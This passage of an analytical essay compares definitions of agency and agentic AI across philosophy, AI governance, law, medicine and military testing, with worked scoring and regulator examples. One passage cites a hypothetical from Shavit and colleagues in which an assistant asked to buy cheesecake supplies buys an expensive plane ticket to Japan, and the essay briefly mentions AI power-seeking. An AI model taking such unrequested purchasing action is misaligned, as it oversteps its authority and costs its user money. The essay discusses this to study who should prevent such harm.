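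Someone who watches a single game sees the machine respond to its opponent and choose between moves, but can't see it learn. Over a tournament, its play improves, so it is also adaptable and counts as an agent. Someone who opens the boxes and reads the instructions finds a fixed rule for adding and removing beads. At this level, the machine only changes the contents of the boxes according to that rule, so it is not adaptable and doesn't count as an agent.

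Critics of the intentional stance object that it makes agency depend on the observer's ignorance, and the same objection applies here. For example, a company could end its program's agency by publishing the code. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels to examine differences between people and computers, and asks whether a program that changes its own code could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. A designer can hardly settle that question by adopting the viewpoint of a user who never sees the code.

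The three-property definition is less exposed to this problem. Opening the matchboxes reveals the internal state that the machine's moves depend on, which supports the claim that it has some autonomy. Looking more closely inside a system can't turn an internal cause into an external one as long as the system's boundary stays the same.

A level can still leave out too much. Another of Floridi and Sanders's examples is a paint that changes its electrical properties when the structure beneath it vibrates. An observer who measures only the paint sees it change without a stimulus and may call it autonomous, but an observer who also records the vibrations can see the trigger. To judge the three properties, an observer therefore needs to record every relevant input that crosses the boundary, any state that lasts from one input to the next, and the outcome the behaviour might be directed at. The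 observation also has to last long enough, since watching a sleeping cat for thirty seconds would not show that cats can act without being prompted.

### Whether the verdict is arbitrary

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every part of a definition of agency depends on choices like these. It adapts four conditions from Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent must be an individual, be the source of its own action, have goals or norms, and adapt its behaviour to pursue them. Checking any of the four requires a choice that facts about the system don't determine, and together these choices form a reference frame.

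Judging whether a system is an individual requires choosing where to draw its boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which can be part of the person or part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing with it. Similarly, a learning program's boundary could include the random-number generator and every layer of its neural network, or only the last few layers. The best policy available to the program can depend on which boundary is chosen.

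Whether a system is the source of its action depends on which causes the observer includes in the model. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the wall is not the source of its fall, whereas a bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats. But choosing different variables can make an agent appear in a causal model or disappear from it, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledged about their own method.

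If trivial goals count, every system has some goal, a problem that McGregor and colleagues made precise. For example, a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The observer therefore has to choose a principle that separates meaningful goals from trivial ones.

Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes count. A program that turns left at red doors and right at blue ones adapts in the sense that it changes its behaviour to suit its input, but not in the sense of changing the rule it follows.

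Proactivity isn't one of the four conditions, but the argument also applies to it. Whether a trigger counts as external depends on where the system's boundary is drawn, and whether something counts as new depends on how the observer reads the request.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their argument shows only that a verdict is relative to a frame. Two plausible frames that give different verdicts are enough to show that. Showing that a verdict is arbitrary would also require showing that no frame is better than another. They leave open how to choose a frame, and suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be the criterion. Their argument is philosophical and does not include a formal proof or a mathematical definition of a frame.

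Speed is relative but not arbitrary. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 km/h relative to the track. Everyone who uses the same frame gets the same answer, and there is a rule for converting between frames. Observers who make the same choices can also agree about agency if they state those choices precisely enough, but there is no comparable rule for converting between different choices. Floridi and Sanders addressed the charge of relativism in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004), where agenthood is one of the test cases. Some levels of abstraction explain more or fit the data better than others, so stating a level doesn't justify choosing it.

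Some choices in a frame are also freer than others. Changing the boundary mostly changes which system is being judged. A person and a person with a stick are different candidates, so they can receive different verdicts without contradiction. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their argument doesn't rest on individuality alone. The choice of causes can be mistaken. A model of the piloted drone that leaves out the radio link wrongly makes the drone look like the source of its own flight. The choices about goals and adaptation are freer, because sensible observers can disagree about how simple or useful a description has to be.

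One way to test a verdict is to vary the frame within reason and see whether the verdict changes. A rock remains a non-agent unless the frame allows goals that predict nothing. A cat remains an agent whether or not the boundary includes its collar, and whether the observer watches for a day or a week. The verdict on the thermostat does change, because it has no initiative alone but plenty in combination with the owner who sets it. Whether the thermostat is an agent depends on the frame, just as whether a shop is on the left depends on which way the observer is facing, so a useful answer has to state the frame.

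### Seven cases

The verdicts below use working readings of the three properties. A system is autonomous if its own state, and not outside control alone, determines what it does. It is proactive if it determines whether or when to start, and intentional if it adjusts to changes so as to reach the same outcome. All three properties must apply to the same course of action. The verdicts also assume that the observer knows the inputs and can watch for as long as necessary.

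| System | Autonomy | Proactivity | Intentionality | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock on a hillside | No: the slope and gravity settle its path | No: something has to dislodge it | No: it registers nothing | No |
| Thermostat, without its owner | Weak: in a narrow temperature band, it leaves the boiler on or off as it was | No: it gives a fixed response to the temperature | Yes: it heats for longer on colder days to reach the same temperature | No |
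| Bacterium | Yes: its chemistry affects how it swims | Weak: it changes direction without an outside event | Yes: it corrects its course towards food | Yes, narrowly |
| Self-driving car, without its passenger | Yes: it chooses its lane, speed and route | Yes: it changes lanes before an exit, and sooner in heavy traffic | Yes: it goes round a closed road | Yes |
| Chatbot answering one prompt | Partial: the user sets the task but not the wording | No: it runs only when prompted | Partial: it aims at an answer but has little chance to check the result | No |
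| Language-model agent with tools and a control loop | Yes: its stored results affect its next step | Sometimes: it may take up work that the request didn't include | Yes: it tries another site when one fails | Yes, if it takes some initiative |
| Company, including its staff | Yes: its plans and records shape its decisions | Yes: it may develop a product before anyone asks for one | Yes: it finds another supplier when one closes | Yes |

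The bacterium is the least certain of the cases that meet the definition. *E. coli* swims roughly straight for about a second, tumbles, and sets off in a new direction. It tumbles even when its surroundings are uniform, and less often when the food around it is increasing. The timing of each tumble is largely random, a little like the decay of a uranium atom. But the bacterium detects recent changes in its surroundings, which affect how often it tumbles, whereas an atom detects nothing. Someone who thinks initiative requires more than changing the odds of a tumble will exclude bacteria.

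The passenger chooses the destination, so the self-driving car is autonomous mainly in how it gets there. Its initiative is also limited to the journey. A car that only keeps itself in lane while a person drives is closer to the thermostat, because it makes the same kind of correction whenever it drifts.

The definition classifies systems, and it doesn't require every action of an agent to be proactive. A person who tells a stranger the time is only responding to a question, but she is still an agent because other things she does, such as leaving early to avoid the rain, meet all three conditions. A chatbot without a control loop does nothing between prompts, so it fails the proactivity condition.

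A single chatbot reply can show some initiative, such as a warning the user didn't ask for. If the warning also met the conditions for autonomy and intentionality, the definition would make the chatbot an agent because of one sentence. It seems more sensible to say that the chatbot is slightly proactive, which a yes-or-no judgement can't express.

The company is an agent only if the system's boundary includes its staff. Without them, it is a registered name and a bank account, which do nothing by themselves. Even with its staff included, a subsidiary whose parent company makes all its decisions lacks autonomy in much the same way as the piloted drone, however busy its staff are and however often its products change. The larger group might still be an agent, because some groups hold positions that differ from those of most of their members.

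### Combining the scores

A yes-or-no verdict requires treating entries such as "weak" and "sometimes" as either yes or no. Scores between 0 and 1 would preserve the differences, but they require a rule for combining them and a threshold for counting as an agent. The scores below are invented to show how the combining rule affects the verdict.

| System | Autonomy | Proactivity | Intentionality | Mean | Minimum |
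|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Thermostat | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Chess program that computes only on its turn | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 0 |

The language-model agent and the thermostat both pass a threshold of 0.35 on the mean, but of the two, only the language-model agent passes a threshold of 0.25 on the minimum.

Raising the threshold on the mean to 0.5 would also exclude the thermostat, but not the chess program. No threshold on the mean can admit the language-model agent and exclude the chess program, because the chess program's mean is higher. A system that completely lacks one property can have a mean of up to 2/3, so the threshold would have to be above 2/3 to make all three properties necessary. That would exclude the language-model agent too.

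The minimum fits the three-property definition better than the mean because a zero for any property always excludes a system. However, it depends only on the lowest score. If a more careful test put the language-model agent's proactivity at 0.2 instead of 0.3, its minimum would fall below the 0.25 threshold and the verdict would change, while its mean would only fall from 0.60 to 0.57. A system that scores 0.3 on all three properties also ranks equal to the language-model agent, whose other two scores are higher.

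Multiplying the scores and taking the cube root is a compromise. A system that lacks any one property is still excluded, but strength in one property can partly make up for weakness in another. The language-model agent scores (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7)^(1/3), or about 0.55, the system with 0.3 throughout scores 0.30, and the thermostat and the chess program both score 0.

All these rules assume that a score of 0.3 for proactivity is comparable to 0.3 for intentionality, which is hard to justify when the scores come from different tests. Setting a separate threshold for each property avoids the comparison. For example, an agent might need at least 0.4 for autonomy, 0.2 for proactivity and 0.5 for intentionality. The language-model agent meets all three requirements, and the thermostat fails only on proactivity. Another option is to publish the separate scores as an agency profile and give no overall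 verdict.

A threshold has to exclude every clear non-agent and include every clear agent. Suppose rocks and mousetraps have a minimum of 0 and a cat has a minimum of 0.7. Any threshold above 0 and up to 0.7 then classifies all three correctly. The language-model agent's minimum of 0.3 lies inside that range, so the clear cases don't determine whether it is an agent. That depends on where someone sets the threshold, and they should set it before looking at the scores for disputed systems.

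### Revising the definition or accepting the verdict

An odd result on a disputed case is a weak reason to revise a definition. People disagree about whether thermostats are agents, so any definition that classifies them will seem wrong to someone. Excluding cats or admitting rocks would be a more serious failure, but it would still be worth checking the system's boundary and the level of detail in its description before changing the conditions. For example, someone who has watched a program book a flight may find it odd that a language model is not an agent, until she notices that the program included a control loop and tools as well as the model.

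The definition still gives some odd results. The predictive heating controller, for example, counts as an agent under the working readings. Requiring a proactive system to choose what to do as well as when to start would exclude the controller, but it would probably also exclude the bacterium, which chooses little more than when to tumble.

A biologist who wants to keep counting bacteria as agents could require self-maintenance instead, but this would exclude the self-driving car and the booking program. Someone who wants to classify only machines and software doesn't need to include bacteria, so the stricter reading of proactivity may be a good fix for her. She would still have to run the other cases again, because the self-driving car would now qualify only if it chooses more than the timing of a lane change.

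## Fitting the definition to a particular use

A regulator deciding which software to inspect gains little from learning that companies, bacteria and self-driving cars are all agents. She can write a narrower definition for her own purpose, as most people who work with AI agents have done. That definition will probably sort her current cases better than a general one, but it will make her results harder to compare with those of other fields, and it may fail when the technology changes.

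Comparing systems is already a problem in AI research. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) describes two papers on "agents" from the same conference. One uses a hierarchy of language models to make medical decisions, and the other uses reinforcement learning to produce agents that play hide-and-seek and look for treasure. A definition that requires a language model covers only the medical system. With a general definition, a reader can ask the same questions about both, such as whether the system starts anything unprompted or tries another method when one fails.

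Definitions that name a technology also become outdated as the technology changes. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. One of them, by Masterman and colleagues in 2024, describes AI agents as "language model-powered entities" that plan and act. This definition excludes the Go program AlphaGo and any future system that plans and acts without a language model. Russell and Norvig's 1995 definition has outlasted several kinds of AI, but it excludes almost nothing, because it covers anything that perceives and acts.

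### A regulator with 100 systems

Suppose a regulator has records of 100 systems, of which 20 need oversight. A general definition of agency flags 60 systems, including all 20. A narrow definition, which covers only language models that direct their own tools, flags 18, including 15 of the 20. To compare the definitions, we can calculate what share of the flags are right and what share of the needed cases each definition catches:

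general: 20/60 ≈ 33% of flags right, 20/20 = 100% of needed cases caught

narrow: 15/18 ≈ 83% of flags right, 15/20 = 75% of needed cases caught

If the regulator inspects every flagged system, the general definition leads to 40 needless inspections and the narrow one to 3. The general definition catches 5 more systems but leads to 37 more needless inspections, so it is the better choice if missing one system is worse than making about 7.4 needless inspections (37/5). That could easily be true for systems that adjust drug doses, but it is less likely for systems that recommend recipes.

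Suppose ten systems of a new kind arrive. They plan and use tools without a language model, and all ten need oversight. Or suppose the new arrivals are instead 20 harmless characters in a training game, which count as agents under the general definition because they pursue their own aims.

| Situation | Definition | Flagged | Flagged correctly | Flags that are right | Needed cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
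| Original 100 systems | General | 60 | 20 | 33% | 100% |
| Original 100 systems | Narrow | 18 | 15 | 83% | 75% |
| With 10 new tool-users | General | 70 | 30 | 43% | 100% |
| With 10 new tool-users | Narrow | 18 | 15 | 83% | 50% |
| With 20 game characters | General | 80 | 20 | 25% | 100% |
| With 20 game characters | Narrow | 18 | 15 | 83% | 75% |

When the new tool-users arrive, the narrow definition catches only half of the systems that need inspection, down from three quarters. Its flags are still right 83% of the time, so a regulator who looks only at flagged systems would not notice the drop. The general definition now catches 15 extra systems for the same 37 needless inspections, which makes it the better choice if a miss is worse than about 2.5 needless inspections. The game characters leave the narrow definition's results unchanged but reduce the general definition's share of correct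 flags to a quarter.

The regulator could also use both definitions, one after the other. She could send a questionnaire to the makers of the 60 agents among the original 100 systems, then inspect only the agents whose makers' answers show a need for oversight. If a questionnaire costs a tenth as much as an inspection and correctly identifies the 20 agents that need oversight, she pays for the equivalent of 26 inspections instead of 60. In practice, a questionnaire would misclassify some agents.

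The 100% in this example also overstates how well the general definition would do. A chatbot that gives dangerous chemical advice only when asked lacks proactivity, so the three-property definition excludes it, but it may well need oversight. No definition of agency can cover every dangerous system, because some dangerous systems are not agents.

### Profiles in place of a verdict

Another response is to describe how a system is agentic without deciding whether it is an agent. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 white paper from OpenAI, saw no clear line between "agents" and the AI systems of the time, such as GPT-4. They wrote instead of "agenticness", which is a matter of degree and has four components:

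- goal complexity: how hard the goal would be for a person, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve;
- environmental complexity: how varied the settings are in which it succeeds, so an expert at every board game scores higher than an expert at chess alone;
- adaptability: how well it copes with the unexpected, which human customer-service staff do better than a system with fixed rules;
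- independent execution: how reliably it achieves its goals without much human intervention or supervision.

Shavit and colleagues wanted to work out what each party should do to prevent harm. In one of their examples, a user outside Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company that deployed it could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have declined to let the assistant buy things. None of these precautions depends on whether the assistant is officially an agent. Their examples mostly rank one system against another, which is enough for this purpose but doesn't provide a score that could be used in a rule.

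Dung had the more general aim of comparing people, animals and AI systems, and of helping with two questions in ethics: whether agency contributes to moral status, and when AI systems might seek power. His profile of agency has five dimensions. Goal-directedness means seeking or maintaining certain states despite disturbances. Autonomy begins with starting one's own behaviour and increases with reliance on learning instead of built-in knowledge. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. Planning requires a learned sensitivity to what will be useful later. Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons. Dung thinks anything that has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, and endorse or revise them, has this ability.

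Two of these names also appear in the three-property list, but with different meanings. Dung's minimal autonomy is closer to proactivity, since it concerns who starts the behaviour. His goal-directedness is close to the working reading of intentionality, while what he calls intentionality is much more demanding. Anyone comparing profiles from different sources has to match properties by meaning rather than by name.

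Dung also distinguishes levels within a dimension. A pocket calculator has no goal-directedness, because it doesn't keep seeking any state. A chess program has at least the minimal kind. A higher level requires the system to represent how valuable an outcome is and which actions lead to it, instead of only repeating actions that have worked. Psychologists test animals for this by devaluing an outcome. They teach an animal to work for a food, make the food less attractive, for example by letting the animal eat its fill, and see whether it soon works less. An animal that acts from habit tends to keep working.

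A profile can also describe unusual cases better than a yes-or-no verdict. People with locked-in syndrome can communicate with their eyes but cannot otherwise move. Dung gives them high scores on every dimension except efficacy. A yes-or-no definition that required efficacy might not count them as agents at all, which would be absurd.

Dung defends his account by listing six virtues. Two of them, faithfulness to established usage and determinacy, resemble Carnap's criteria of similarity and exactness. An account should also allow agents to have different origins and be made of different materials, give agency a role that intelligence or sentience doesn't already fill, and be informative about how agents differ. Simplicity isn't on the list, and it tends to conflict with informativeness. A biologist sorting thousands of organisms may prefer three rough properties to five dimensions that each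 require separate experiments.

### Comparing profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed their profile for governance. It has four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. A system's autonomy indicates how much monitoring a regulator needs to do. Efficacy, its causal impact on its environment, indicates how much harm it could do. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check that the system is doing what people want. Generality indicates whether rules for one industry are enough. They rated four systems, all of which are now old or have newer versions.

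| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Under Dung's rule, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If we apply this rule to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores, Claude ranks above both AlphaGo and ChatGPT, and the Waymo car ranks above AlphaGo. The other three pairs can't be ranked. The car, for example, is more autonomous than Claude but less general. Adding dimensions would usually reduce the number of pairs that can be ranked.

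This result is reasonable for description, but it is less helpful to an official who has time to inspect Claude or the car, not both, and must decide whether autonomy or generality matters more. That decision belongs to whoever is using the profile, and combining the properties into a total would hide it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score efficacy by combining the size of a system's impact with the kind of environment it acts in, but their three kinds of environment leave out some software. Simulated environments are closed spaces such as games. In mediated environments, the system influences the real world only through people who act on what it produces. In physical environments, it handles material things directly. A program that buys a plane ticket by itself fits none of these, because the airline's database isn't a simulation, nobody has to act on the program's advice, and the program moves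 no material object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do recognise that such cases matter, since they contrast a financial adviser that recommends trades with one that carries out trades worth millions. To cover such software, the scale needs a fourth kind of environment for direct digital action.

They also stress that a profile applies only to a particular version and deployment. New tools can raise a model's efficacy, and added memory can let it pursue more complex goals. They therefore recommend reassessing agents for each deployment, but they leave open how much a system must change to become a different agent.

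### Adding a minimum

Some uses of a definition require a yes-or-no answer. A registration law has to say which companies must register, and a conference on agents has to accept or reject papers. Profiles don't give one unless someone sets thresholds. On Dung's account, however, a system is an agent if it has at least minimal goal-directedness, because he thinks no system can score on the other four dimensions without it. This includes all living things, and even large language models without tools, whose behaviour he thinks we can best predict by attributing to them the goal of predicting text accurately. Under this criterion, the regulator would have to flag nearly every language model in her records.

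Bent sets a stricter minimum for agency and then profiles the systems that meet it. To count as an agent, a system must measurably and persistently change its environment, pursue goals through several steps of planning and action, and keep an up-to-date representation of its situation from one interaction to the next. A simple chatbot does not meet this minimum. Bent rates each system that does as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (consistent operation over time), learning and adaptation, and autonomy.

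A standard robot vacuum cleaner qualifies as an agent. Bent rates it at the threshold level for its interaction with the environment and for its single goal of cleaning. He rates it at the intermediate level for autonomy and temporal coherence, because it stores a map and the location of its charging station. It is weakest on learning, because it can't improve with experience. Language models with tools are borderline, and their classification depends on whether the particular product has a real effect through its tools, tracks its situation and pursues a goal.

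This arrangement gives a benchmark designer a rule for which systems to include and a way to describe how they differ, but it isn't entirely consistent. Bent excludes static expert systems, which answer questions from a fixed set of rules, partly because they don't learn. But learning is not one of the three minimum requirements, and the vacuum cleaner qualifies without learning. The better reason to exclude expert systems is that they only give answers and leave people to act on them.

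Bent's minimum also omits initiative. Autonomy appears only in the graded part, where it means operating without constant guidance, so a program that waits for an instruction before every job could still be an agent. This suits research on AI systems, most of which work on request, but it would not suit a study of how often systems start tasks unprompted.

### Definitions for building and governing AI

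Developers mostly want to distinguish one software design from another. In 2024, Anthropic defined agents as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" and keep control over how they accomplish tasks. LangChain, which makes tools for building such systems, said that an agent uses a language model to decide an application's control flow, meaning which step runs next. Bent quotes both as evidence that companies disagree on the definition.

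Suppose a model reads each email to a shop and sends it to either the refunds department or the complaints department, where ordinary code takes over. LangChain's definition seems to include this program, because the model decides the next step. Anthropic's probably excludes it, because the model doesn't control how the refund is made. The three-property definition also excludes it, because the program acts only when an email arrives.

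*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* places the email program on a scale of how much a model controls what a program does. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. The next level is a "router", such as the email program, which chooses between paths. Higher levels are models that choose which tool to run, and then models that decide whether to continue and what to do at each step. At the top, a model writes and runs new code. The scale supports the paper's main argument that risks to people grow as people give up control.

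The top level of the paper's scale is hard to apply. It requires only that the model create and execute new code, but the introduction says a fully autonomous agent does so "beyond predefined constraints". A coding assistant that can run its code only inside one locked folder would be fully autonomous by the scale but not by the introduction. The difference matters because the paper opposes fully autonomous agents, and the argument against them is much stronger if nothing limits what the code can do.

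Policy bodies need terms that governments can share. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, uses tools as needed to achieve specific goals, and adapts to changing inputs. "Agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods with little supervision.

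This use of "agentic" conflicts with Shavit and colleagues' use. They would call a single program that ran a warehouse for a year without help highly agentic, but under the OECD's description it would be an AI agent and not agentic AI. If a law applied only to agentic AI in the OECD's sense, a company might avoid it by merging its agents into one program that did the same work.

Other governance schemes make little use of the word "agent". As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe it, the EU AI Act sorts systems by overall risk and requires safeguards in proportion. The Society of Automotive Engineers, a standards body, rates driving automation by who must be ready to drive. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4, no driver needs to intervene under those conditions, and at level 5 the car drives itself everywhere. Kasirzadeh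 and Gabriel adapted their autonomy levels from this scale. The driving scale works well for cars because everyone agrees on the task. An AI assistant may do hundreds of tasks, so a single level may not show that it pays bills on its own but asks before sending an email.

### Definitions in law, medicine and military testing

In the common law, agency is a relationship. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the definition in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the most authoritative American text on the subject. Agency arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, shall act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the agent consents. An estate agent fits this definition when she sells a client's house, but not when she paints her own kitchen, because she is then acting only for herself.

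The legal definition makes the principal's control part of agency, whereas the three-property definition treats too much outside control as a reason to deny that something is an agent. The two are compatible, because an estate agent under a seller's control still decides how to describe the house and whom to ring first. But they serve different purposes, so neither can replace the other. Economists use the word "agent" more loosely than lawyers, often applying it to company directors in relation to shareholders, although the *Restatement* says this relationship lacks the defining features of true agency.

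The *Restatement* also states that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and that "at present" programs are instruments of the people who use them. Some legal scholars disagree. Matthew Scherer, for example, points out that agency law already expects agents to use discretion and sometimes to depart from instructions. Others take the same view as the *Restatement*. Anthony Bellia argued in 2001 that a relationship between a user and a bot would be unrecognisable as one between principal and agent. Simon Chesterman raises a practical difficulty. A principal isn't liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, so treating a program as a legal agent could release its user from liability just when the program got out of control.

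Kolt avoids this dispute by defining "AI agent" technically, as a system that can plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement, and by borrowing questions from agency law. Suppose a user tells a program to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling things online. The program is an AI agent because of its technical abilities. The questions from agency law are what it has authority to do, whether it must report back, and whether it may delegate work to another program.

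*Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) finds no uniform terminology and adopts a distinction close to the OECD's: an AI agent performs a specific task, and agentic AI is a coordinated network of such agents. The paper describes an imagined patient with pelvic pain whose care is divided among programs for general practice, surgery, radiology, pathology, scheduling and insurance.

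Focusing on the network makes sense here because one program's output becomes another's input, so an early mistake can spread. It can also be hard to say who is responsible for the result. But a single program that changed a patient's medication would count only as an "AI agent", though a hospital would have just as much reason to supervise it. Ranisch and Salloch also discuss Dung's profile, which could describe that program's autonomy and efficacy without referring to a network.

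Military testers need a definition of agency that helps them recognize when their usual methods stop working. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) treats agency as a continuum. A system shows agency when it pursues assigned goals without step-by-step instructions, acts on its environment without a human intermediary, and adapts to unforeseen circumstances. The paper excludes simple rule-based systems, older forms of machine learning, and generative models that answer once and retain nothing.

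The boundary is drawn there because testers observe a system under some conditions and infer how it will behave in service. Richard and colleagues examined 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions that support this inference. They argue that agentic systems weaken all eight. For example, a system that stores what it learns may behave differently next week even if nobody has updated it, so last week's test results may no longer apply. A system that chooses its own sources may receive inputs that no tester anticipated.

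Richard and colleagues also distinguish the model, the agent (the model with its memory, tools and control loop) and the deployed system, which includes other agents, human operators and their organisation. Passing a test at one level doesn't guarantee good behaviour at the next. Two planning agents might each produce a sound plan, but both plans could require the same aircraft. Testers using a definition that covered only the model would miss the conflict.

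### A restrictive definition for computer science

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* proposes a definition to help design operating systems, programming languages and methods of supervision. It describes an agent by four components, (G, Π, M, E):

- G is the goal, which may be incomplete or change over time;
- Π is a policy generator, which works out courses of action while the system is running;
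- M is memory that lasts from one interaction to the next and influences later behaviour;
- E is the interface with the environment, meaning the actions the agent can take and the observations it can receive.

Π excludes most of the systems that don't qualify as agents. The paper's example of a non-agent is a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of computers in a desired state. It runs continuously, acts without being asked and repairs faults, so it might pass the three-property test. But its developers decided in advance how it should respond to each kind of fault, so it executes a policy rather than generating one. A language model without memory fails because it lacks M and doesn't pursue goals across interactions.

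The paper places systems on a continuum from fixed procedures, through adjustable policies and planners, to open-ended policy generators. Traditional planners and open-ended generators both work out new courses of action, but engineers first give a traditional planner a model of the possible states and what each action does. An open-ended generator has to discover much of this while running, for example by finding out what an unfamiliar tool does.

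Distinguishing fixed policies from those formed while a system runs is useful for deciding what engineers can check beforehand, because they can't inspect a policy that doesn't exist yet. The distinction is odd for other purposes. A robot vacuum cleaner with a fixed program would probably not count as an agent, although it acts in the room much as a more flexible one would. The paper also describes the four components only in conceptual terms and leaves a formal model for later research.

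The definition leaves out authority because authority concerns the relationship between an agent and its principal. A program may be able to delete a database without having permission to do so. Leaving authority out keeps the legal question separate from the technical one, so a program's classification doesn't change when a user withdraws permission.

The table compares several of these definitions on three cases.

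| Definition | Robot vacuum cleaner | Flight-booking program | Human travel agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three properties | Yes | Yes, if it takes some initiative | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2024 | No: it has no language model | Yes, if the model directs the work | No |
| Bent | Yes | Yes, if it tracks its situation between interactions | Outside its scope |
| Common law | No | No, at present | Yes, when acting for a client |
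| *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* | Probably not: its designers fixed its policy | Yes, if it has lasting memory | Outside its scope |

### Agency and capability

A system can become more capable without becoming more of an agent. A translation program that learns 50 more languages can do more, but it still translates only when someone supplies a text. A bacterium, by contrast, may be an agent despite having very little ability. Dung uses the example of bacteria to argue that agency and intelligence are different properties.

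Profiles of agency don't always separate it from generality. Shavit and colleagues call agenticness conceptually distinct from performance and generality, but their goal complexity includes how wide a range of goals a system can achieve, which is hard to distinguish from generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include generality as a separate dimension. Dung expects higher levels of planning to correlate strongly with general intelligence. The translation program could therefore score higher on some of these scales just by learning more languages.

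A regulator may accept that, because a more capable system can do more harm. But it is a problem for someone who wants to know whether a system is an agent, and for the design of benchmarks. Bent complains that several recent benchmarks for AI agents test parts of agency without adequately defining an agent. A benchmark that reports only the proportion of tasks completed may mostly measure capability.

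Suppose two booking programs each attempt 100 bookings. Program A completes 90, but the traveller approves every step and solves most of the problems. Program B completes 60 without help. An airline's site fails during 20 of each program's bookings. Program A finds another way without help in 5 of these cases, and program B does so in 15. Program A completes more bookings, but program B shows more of the autonomy and intentionality that the three-property definition requires.

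Even recovering when a website fails takes some skill, so no behavioural test of independence can completely exclude the effect of capability. But a benchmark can report completed tasks, human interventions, unassisted recoveries and unprompted actions separately. Readers could then see whether a new model has become more independent or just better at reading web pages.

### Narrowing without changing the subject

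The safest way to narrow a general definition is to add conditions to it. If the regulator starts with the three properties and also requires the ability to spend money, everything she flags is still an agent in the general sense. Replacing a condition is riskier because the new definition may include things the general one excludes, in which case it is no longer just a narrower version. For example, a definition that dropped proactivity and required a language model would include the program that sorts emails.

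This check is necessary but not sufficient. Anyone who is an agent in law is probably also an agent in the general sense, but the law is concerned with a different subject, a relationship between two parties. It therefore also helps to ask whether the narrow definition could stop applying without any change in the system or its behaviour. An estate agent stops being a client's agent when the contract ends, even if she keeps showing people round the house.

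An added condition usually works better as a limit on a rule's scope than as part of the definition of "agent". "This rule applies to agents that can spend more than £1,000" excludes other agents from the rule without implying that they aren't agents. If the limit later rises to £5,000, the definition doesn't have to change, and people in other fields can still compare their cases.

Conditions about what a system does tend to last longer than conditions about its technology. In the regulator's example, the narrow definition missed the ten new systems because they had no language model. Suppose she broadens it to cover any system that directs its own tools, and this adds only those ten. The definition then covers 28 systems, including 25 of the 30 that need oversight. This means 89% of the systems it covers need oversight, up from 83%, and it covers 83% of those that need oversight, up from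 50%. The broader wording might also cover some older systems that don't need oversight, so she should test it on her existing records first.

Capability, risk and permission are best recorded separately from the verdict on agency, so that a harmless system can still count as an agent and a dangerous chatbot can require oversight without being called one. If the regulator needs a word for dangerous agents, she can use "high-risk agent", which makes clear that she has added a condition. Using "agentic AI" for a network of agents is less clear, because readers who know the term from Shavit and colleagues will expect a different meaning.

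A regulator using a narrow definition also needs to check some of the systems that the definition doesn't flag. It leaves 82 of the original 100 systems unflagged, and 5 of those need oversight. A random sample of 20 from the 82 would include about 1.2 of those 5 on average, and would include none of them about a quarter of the time. After the ten new systems arrive, 15 of the 92 unflagged systems need oversight, and a sample of 20 would include about 3.3 of them on average. Repeating the sample every year would give the regulator a fair chance of noticing this change, which checking only flagged systems would never reveal.
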